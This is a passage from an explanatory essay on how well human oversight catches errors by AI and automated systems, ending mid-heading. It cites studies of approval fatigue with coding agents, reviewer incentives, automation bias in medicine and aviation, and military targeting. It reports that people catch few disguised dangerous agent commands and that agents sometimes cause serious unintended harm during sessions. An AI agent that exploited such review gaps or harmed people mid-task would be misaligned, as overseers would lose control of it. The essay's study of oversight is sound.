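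Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied whether the number of alerts wears clinicians down. Among 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. But the clinicians did not gradually lose interest in newly introduced alerts, so load and repetition seem to be the problem rather than the passing of time.

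### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files, and may ask its user to approve some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The user must judge each request as an expert would while keeping track of what the agent has already done. This position paper reports no new measurements. Its evidence comes from older automation research, early studies of agents and users' own accounts.

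Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 93 per cent of requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, but that is weak evidence of inattention, since the excellent reviewer in the example above approves almost 98 per cent of outputs. The number of users who have arranged not to be asked is more telling. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62 per cent have bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

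New users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic research reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber puts the share at over 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users are moving from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), and may be replacing many careless checks with a few better-chosen ones.

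Approval rates do not measure how many bad requests people stop. In Anthropic's tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, and an automatic classifier caught it 89 per cent of the time. In real use, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent with the classifier, though users may prefer manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the difference. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, because it made the classifier the default for many subscribers in August 2026. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low for a check meant to stop dangerous commands.

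In a controlled experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but had a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They caught 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

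The rarity of errors cannot explain this result, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks. Some participants ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Skill helped, with advanced programmers catching 57 per cent of silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, though each group had only six or seven people. Participants also spent longer on the task when they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it, and a larger share of that time passed without any typing. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes would miss the reading and thinking that seem to matter.

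Long runs make errors harder to trace. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and its visible effect appeared much later. In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A human supervisor would have had the same evidence, but would have had to find it among everything else in the record. Many organisations reduce this problem by keeping runs short. In a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 68 per cent of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

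### Similar accuracy, different workloads

A more accurate AI system can need more human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audit cases, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated how confident it was, so that a clinician could review the least confident answers. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To meet a reliability target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 per cent.

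The difference depends on how well a system's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points above the target to allow for chance. By a rough calculation, people would have had to review nearly half the cases for either system if the cases had been picked at random.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of cases right whatever their workload, and no clinician reviewed the cases. No arrangement in the study could therefore exceed 90 per cent reliability. If a heavier workload makes reviewers less accurate, GPT-5.4's disadvantage would probably be larger. Selecting doubtful cases also means that reviewers see errors more often, which should make them readier to object, but it leaves answers that are confident and wrong unchecked.

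### Paying someone to keep looking

Checking takes effort, so an employer who wants people to check has to give them a reason to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that providing this incentive becomes more expensive as the machine improves. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this claim in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

In their model, a machine errs with probability *p*. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a personal cost *c*(*e*), and catches a share *q*(*e*) of the machine's errors. The final output is therefore correct with probability 1 − *p* + *p* × *q*(*e*). The employer cannot see the effort, and in the simplest case pays a reward *R* for each correct output. A little more effort raises the worker's expected pay at the rate *R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) and raises the cost at the rate *c*′(*e*). A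 self-interested worker adds effort until the two are equal, so the reward needed to sustain a given effort is

*R* = *c*′(*e*) / [*p* × *q*′(*e*)]

The worker is rewarded for effort only when the machine has made an error. If errors become ten times rarer, the reward has to be ten times larger to keep the worker equally careful.

Suppose the worker's effort *e* catches a share *q*(*e*) = *e* of errors and costs the worker the equivalent of *e*²/2 dollars per output. Catching 80 per cent of errors then costs the worker 32 cents per output. To induce that effort, the employer must offer $8 per correct output if the machine errs once in 10 outputs, $80 if it errs once in 100, and $800 if it errs once in 1,000. Nearly all of that money pays the worker for outputs that the machine got right by itself.

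If one output in 1,000 contains an error, checking is worth the worker's effort whenever a missed error costs more than $400. But the employer has to pay about $800 per output to get the worker to check, which is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than a million dollars. When the cost falls between $400 and a million dollars, a rational employer goes without a check that would have been worth the effort. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative adds that firms might instead delay adopting better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Very high stakes can still justify the expense, so the model does not imply that the check must be weakest where errors cost most.

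Changing the design of the bonus does not remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, although the minimum they derive for these more general schemes can rise much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*.

The result assumes that workers care only about pay and effort, that they know how often the machine errs, and that each further bit of effort is harder and achieves less. It also assumes that workers cannot tell in advance which outputs are likely to be wrong, though the Wharton summary notes that oversight becomes cheaper when the machine has predictable weak spots. Finally, the result depends heavily on the assumption that pay cannot be negative. In the example, a fine of $800 for each missed error would motivate the worker just as well as the reward,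 and a careful worker would pay it on only one output in 5,000, or 16 cents per output on average. Few employees would accept such a fine, but professional pride or the fear of dismissal or disgrace may have a similar effect.

There is less evidence than theory about how people respond to better AI. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua with 181 professional recruiters. Those with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

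Even a worker who bears the full consequences of a missed error may check less as the AI improves. In Lijo's (2026) model in *Counting the Bandages*, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to fix, but the worker loses 600 minutes if it slips through. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85 per cent of the AI's drafts contain an error. While the AI's error rate is above that threshold, the share of drafts with a missed error stays at 0.85 per cent as the AI improves, because the worker checks less to save time. If a missed error lost the worker a hundred times as much time, checking would be worthwhile down to about one error in 12,000 drafts. In this model, high stakes keep a reviewer checking, provided the consequences fall on the reviewer.

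Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told the reviewer that the AI writing the drafts made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

### What helps with overload

Planting errors makes them less rare and gives reviewers more reason to look for them. Airports do this by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In Yin and colleagues' pay model, the employer plants errors in a known share of tasks and pays a bonus for each one caught. In the numerical example, planting errors in 5 per cent of outputs and paying $16 for each catch would sustain the same effort for 64 cents per output, plus the cost of planting them. The employer would not have to raise the bonus as the machine improves. The reviewer from the start of this section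 would also be right about two times in three when objecting, instead of one in 26.

Yin and colleagues simulated their workers, so their results do not show that real people would respond this way. Experiments with people suggest that encountering errors helps, at least briefly. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report rare ones afterwards. In the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, but if the pattern holds, planted errors would have to be frequent. Participants also improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though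 practice may explain some of the improvement.

Planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. They must also be harmless if the reviewer misses them. Airport software can immediately reveal that a knife was fictional, but a false target in a live weapons system would itself be dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors for AI agents and suggest that a miss could trigger a break or a change of task. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and they do not measure its effects.

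The best evidence for breaks and rotation comes from monotonous watching tasks. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. The English mammography trial suggests that people who set their own pace may gain less from breaks and rotation.

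Another option is to show fewer weak warnings. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians accepted 29 per cent of the moderately serious alerts at the hospital where the software ranked warnings by severity, and 10 per cent at the one where it showed them all the same way. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and 29 per cent is still low.

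An organisation can also stop asking people to check the easy cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated those cases and sent the rest to people, together with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from the automation rather than from showing people the prediction. This approach depends on the AI being reliably right when it is confident, which somebody has to establish separately.

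Random sampling can help to show how often the machine fails, but it stops few errors, since a reviewer who checks 5 per cent of outputs can catch at most about 5 per cent of the errors. To be 95 per cent confident that the machine errs less than once in 1,000 outputs, an organisation would need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors. This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss nothing, so they need far more time and information per output than someone approving outputs as they arrive.

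## Automation bias, complacency and lost skill

A reviewer with plenty of time and only one output to check can still approve it when it is wrong, because seeing the machine's answer changes how people look at the evidence. This automation bias leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. In the catch-rate formula, omission errors lower the share of errors that people notice, and commission errors can also lower the share that they judge correctly.

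### Bias, complacency and justified trust

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has been reliable so far. A complacent operator may not look at the instruments at all, while someone with automation bias may study them and still accept the machine's answer. Anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first answer one sees, can happen with advice from any source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary way people take advice when they are unsure.

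Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting an algorithm's advice even though the evidence favours relying on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) mentions the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from their ship's combat system.

Deferring to a machine is often right. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions with 75 per cent accuracy, an AI answers them with 96 per cent accuracy, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right eight times out of nine, so the doctor should normally defer. But a doctor who always defers catches none of the AI's errors. If a fault cuts the AI's accuracy to 50 per cent, it is right in only one disagreement out of four, and the doctor should stop deferring. People's trust in the AI is justified only if they notice such changes,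 and automation bias makes them slow to do so.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the idea in experiments in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a test with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

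Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44, or 41 per cent. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Yet the aid improved overall performance. Students who used it gave 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. An employer deciding whether to install the aid would care most about that total, but a lawmaker who relies on people to catch its mistakes should care more about the 12 events where it failed.

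The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who thought it gave bad instructions more often did make fewer errors, but a low opinion of the aid was not enough to make people check it.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling people in training that they must verify. Students who learned about the two types of error in advance followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. The EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately. That is more independence than Skitka's pairs had, since they shared a screen and one member pressed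 all the buttons. But two people who have seen the machine's answer may still make the same mistake.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar behaviour among airline pilots in 1998. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire alert in the simulator shut down the healthy engine, although the pilots said in interviews that they would not do so on such an alert alone. Pilots also tended to remember supporting signs that had never appeared. Overseers may therefore sincerely give accident investigators a false account of why they agreed with a machine.

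In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work alongside research on complacency and argued that automation bias and complacency are both largely problems of attention. While a machine works, people learn that they can safely look elsewhere, especially when they have other tasks, and the habit grows stronger the longer nothing goes wrong. When the machine fails, they may not look at the contrary evidence, may look without taking it in, or may discount it. Trust drops after a failure and recovers slowly. The review found the problem in experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor simple instructions removed it. People noticed more failures when a machine's reliability had varied than when it had been constant.

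Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected that rare checking does not prove complacency. If a machine seldom fails, the best strategy may be to check it rarely, and someone who does so will still miss some failures. To show that a person was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have checked, but most studies only count the failures they missed.

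### Radiologists who see a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had supplied them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

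*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller test in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. They read the same 20 cases with and without AI marks, and some of the marks pointed to harmless features. The table shows how experience affected both results.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called normal, no AI | Same scans called normal, false AI mark |
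|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. It completely protected the most experienced readers of brain scans, although each group in that study had only three people. The very experienced mammogram readers still got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

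In the mammography study, the 80 per cent is the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. They had a suggestion for every case, so the study didn't measure their accuracy unaided. The correct suggestions may have helped them, and if so, the drop to 20 per cent exaggerates how much wrong advice lowers accuracy compared with working alone. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The sample also included many beginners. According to Diagnostic Imaging, 11 of the 27 radiologists were inexperienced, with an average of five months of reading mammograms.

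Omission errors appear in radiology too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The group was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but screening programmes need this ability if they rely on people to find cancers the AI misses.

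### Identifying aircraft

The largest experiment comes from security studies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was wrong half the time, and participants could change their answers. They did so in 23 per cent of those rounds.

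People's willingness to switch their answers after AI advice rose and then fell with their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

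Switching is not necessarily automation bias, however, because half of the advice was correct. The participants also had little to lose by following the advice, because they were poor at the task. Even in the untimed practice rounds, they identified only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing.

The follow-up has the same problem. Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public. They were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, while the public responded almost the same way in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may produce better-calibrated trust, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.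 The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and people who can do a task have less reason to take advice on it. The cadets' sensitivity to testing is therefore better evidence of calibration than their lower rate of switching.

Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. If overseers behave the same way, high stakes could make them less prone to automation bias but more likely to override the system when it is right. That would count against the idea that human checks get worse simply because more is at risk.

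### Outcomes that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would correct a bad AI once they saw what happened to their patients. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and saw the outcome after each decision. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

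Participants gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians gave ratings of 68 and 47 for the two groups.

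Following a label limits what people can learn about it, which is part of the explanation. In the first experiment, physicians treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would also make recovery rates differ by ten points or more about half the time. A physician who started with some confidence in the AI could reasonably have kept it.

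Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible when doctors know nothing about the disease, and that participants probably assumed someone had validated the system. These points explain less well why physicians rated a useless drug as fairly effective even for the patients whom the AI had marked as unlikely to benefit. The physicians were therefore also misjudging cause and effect, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

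### A heart-sound AI that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what laws expect of an overseer, which is to notice that a trusted system has stopped working and overrule it. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They saw each recording as a graph and could replay it as often as they liked. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96 per cent.

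The recordings came in four blocks of ten. Unknown to the participants, the researchers had edited the AI's answers so that 90 per cent were right in the first block, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. In that block, the graph also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing.

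With the AI's help, participants classified 81.5 per cent of recordings correctly in the first block and 58.3 per cent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, which got 90 per cent right. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than people working without it. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block and the second in the other three.

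The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer there meant that someone had overridden the AI. People therefore caught 58 per cent of the AI's errors and accepted the other 42 per cent.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed it getting less reliable. Many people were therefore overriding individual answers without concluding that the system was failing. In a hospital, this could leave other patients at risk, because a doctor who overrides an answer protects only one patient unless they also report the fault.

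Averaged over all four blocks, people who judged first did as well as those who saw the AI's answer first. The pattern across the blocks differed significantly between the groups, but in the opposite direction from what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. In the last block, 52.1 per cent of final answers were correct among those who judged first, compared with 64.6 per cent in the other group. This gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that a gap of that size would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

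The judge-first group's first answers, given without advice, did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. Fatigue, harder recordings or the mismatched graphs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline. After seeing the advice, people gave up some of the better answers they had reached alone.

Their confidence may explain why. As the AI got worse, people in the judge-first group became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were as good as before. Their confidence had clearly dropped by the third block, while their trust in the AI clearly dropped only in the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy led people to blame themselves when they disagreed with the AI. By the reasoning in the earlier example, they would have been right to do so if the AI had still been that accurate.

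The experiment has important limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, 19 were residents working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Adjusting for experience did not change the results, but with so few experienced physicians the study could easily miss a difference. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. Real faults may also be subtler or intermittent. A system that gets a yes-or-no question wrong every time is stranger than one that has stopped working, since random answers would be right about half the time. On the other hand, the participants did not face the time pressure or workload of a clinic.

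### Why judging first has worked elsewhere

Earlier experiments gave good reason to expect the technique to help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. Some people had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these obstacles reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the AI's answer with an explanation did. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most, but people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it.

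In 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge the guilt of fictional defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong support reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it after.

The studies differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Buçinca and colleagues combined several obstacles and compared them with explanations, whereas Schlicker and colleagues changed only the order of the two answers. The tasks also differed, since someone who disagrees with an AI about the carbohydrates in a meal can reconsider the ingredients, but someone who disagrees about a faint murmur can only replay the sound. The heart-sound participants also had an impressive accuracy figure that no longer applied, and the judge-first group had to watch the AI contradict answers they had just given. If they took each contradiction as proof of their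 own mistake, the procedure would have undermined the independence it was meant to protect. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and with 24 people in each group, chance may account for some of the difference.

Recording an independent first answer can be useful even if the person later abandons it. The doctor who is right 75 per cent of the time alone would initially disagree with a 90 per cent accurate AI on about 30 per cent of yes-or-no cases. If the AI were always wrong, the doctor would initially disagree on 75 per cent. Most participants did not notice the change, but counting first disagreements would have shown it. The count has to use first answers because people who give in to the AI will appear to agree with it in their final answers. Sánchez proposes testing disagreement rates as a safety indicator.

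### Explanations, training and accountability

Many of the explanations that designers hope will make an AI easier to check come from a second calculation made after the answer, which only approximates how the system reached it. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same output, and that a persuasive one may raise trust without helping a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. He prefers explicit estimates of uncertainty and models that people can follow directly. Dratsch likewise told the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias.

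An explanation helps most when it prompts people to re-examine the evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their first reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed the category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may have felt surer without looking at the image again.

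People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half of them could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who had the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no group without the training, so it could not test whether the course reduced the harm. The students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about the specific errors people make, so training may help more when it covers those errors as well as the technology.

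The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, the airline pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But making pilots accountable in order to create that feeling did not significantly change their performance. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. If so, a regulation that assigns responsibility to an overseer will not necessarily make that person more careful.

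### Skill that fades without use

Some direct evidence from medicine now supports Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer practise. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at procedures done without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The estimated drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

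The study did not assign patients or periods at random. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, or something else may have changed at the centres. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. The figures also do not show whether the doctors had become worse at recognising adenomas or had got used to waiting for the software to highlight them. The second would be a form of complacency and might disappear after a few weeks without the software. It is at least plausible, because three months is quick for experienced specialists to lose a skill.

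Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had worked with AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, extends the concern to lawyers who review AI-drafted contracts instead of writing their own, but it does not measure lost skill. It recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots have to fly by hand. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first might also preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes extra time and did not improve accuracy in their experiment.

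Practice without AI also has a downside for patients. In a 685-patient trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. At those rates, a hospital that did one colonoscopy in ten without AI to keep its doctors in practice would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients per 1,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much skill the practice preserves and how often the doctors will need it, and nobody has measured either.

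## What happened to human review in military targeting

In the experiments described so far, nobody's life depended on the participants' answers. Santoro made his claim about military targeting, where people have approved, or failed to stop, attacks that killed the wrong people. Whether these cases support premises 2 to 4 depends on what the reviewer had to do, how much time and information they had, and whether the fault lay in the machine, its data, the review or the organisation that arranged the review. If Santoro is right, people under pressure will miss the machine's errors. A false entry in a database is a different problem, because a reviewer with more time might still not catch it.

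### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. Operators can approve each shot or let the system fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query. The crew believed they were under attack and fired. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. Their response would count as timely under the HCR method.

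The board found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. The board also thought a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

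The Hornet's pilot died without anyone clearly deciding to fire. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot radars showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander told a battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and published a summary in 2005. It described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition sorties, so crews had reason to be more suspicious of missile warnings than they had learned to be. The board also found that the electronic identification of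 friendly aircraft worked poorly and that the batteries were poorly connected to the rest of the air-defence network.

Of the military cases, this one fits premises 2 and 3 best. The crew had a real deadline and little information with which to question the machine. Even so, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. On this view, the Army had a human check in name only, and the shootdowns don't show how well a properly trained and connected crew would have done.

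### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military's Lavender system analyses data on people in Gaza and, according to press reports, scores how likely each person is to be a militant. The most detailed account comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* and Local Call in April 2024. They told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

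The Soufan Center (2026), a security think tank, notes that an operator technically had to review a target flagged by Lavender before a strike, but that reporting from Gaza describes minimal checks. Officers reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on a target, a figure that also appears in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). Abraham's sources said they used that time mainly to confirm the target was a man, since a woman's name meant the machine had made a mistake.

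That check catches only one kind of error, and it cannot catch the misidentification of a man who shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites reported error rates of up to 10 per cent and describes the reviewers as a "rubber stamp". At 10 per cent, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people it identified, although the military did not attack everyone on the list.

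Officers reportedly took 20 seconds to review a target, though they had no deadline like the Patriot crew's minute. At that rate, an officer could review 50 targets in about 17 minutes. Many of the attacks were on people in their homes, so no incoming missile forced a quick decision. Abraham's sources described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets, which seems to have been the main cause of the haste. If their account is right, the military could have allowed longer reviews by accepting fewer strikes.

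The reported error rate came from testing before use, a safeguard of the kind Santoro favours. According to Abraham, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred identifications by hand and found Lavender about 90 per cent accurate. The military then approved its wide use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each identification. The test had measured the errors, but its result became a reason to weaken the later human check. Testing before use protects people only if someone also sets an acceptable error rate and refuses to use a system that exceeds it.

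The Israeli military disputes much of this. In its published reply, it denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and military directives. Officers could have ignored that rule, but the two accounts of what Lavender does still conflict. The critical account rests on anonymous witnesses, and the military has not published records showing how long reviews took or how many targets officers rejected.

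### The school in Minab

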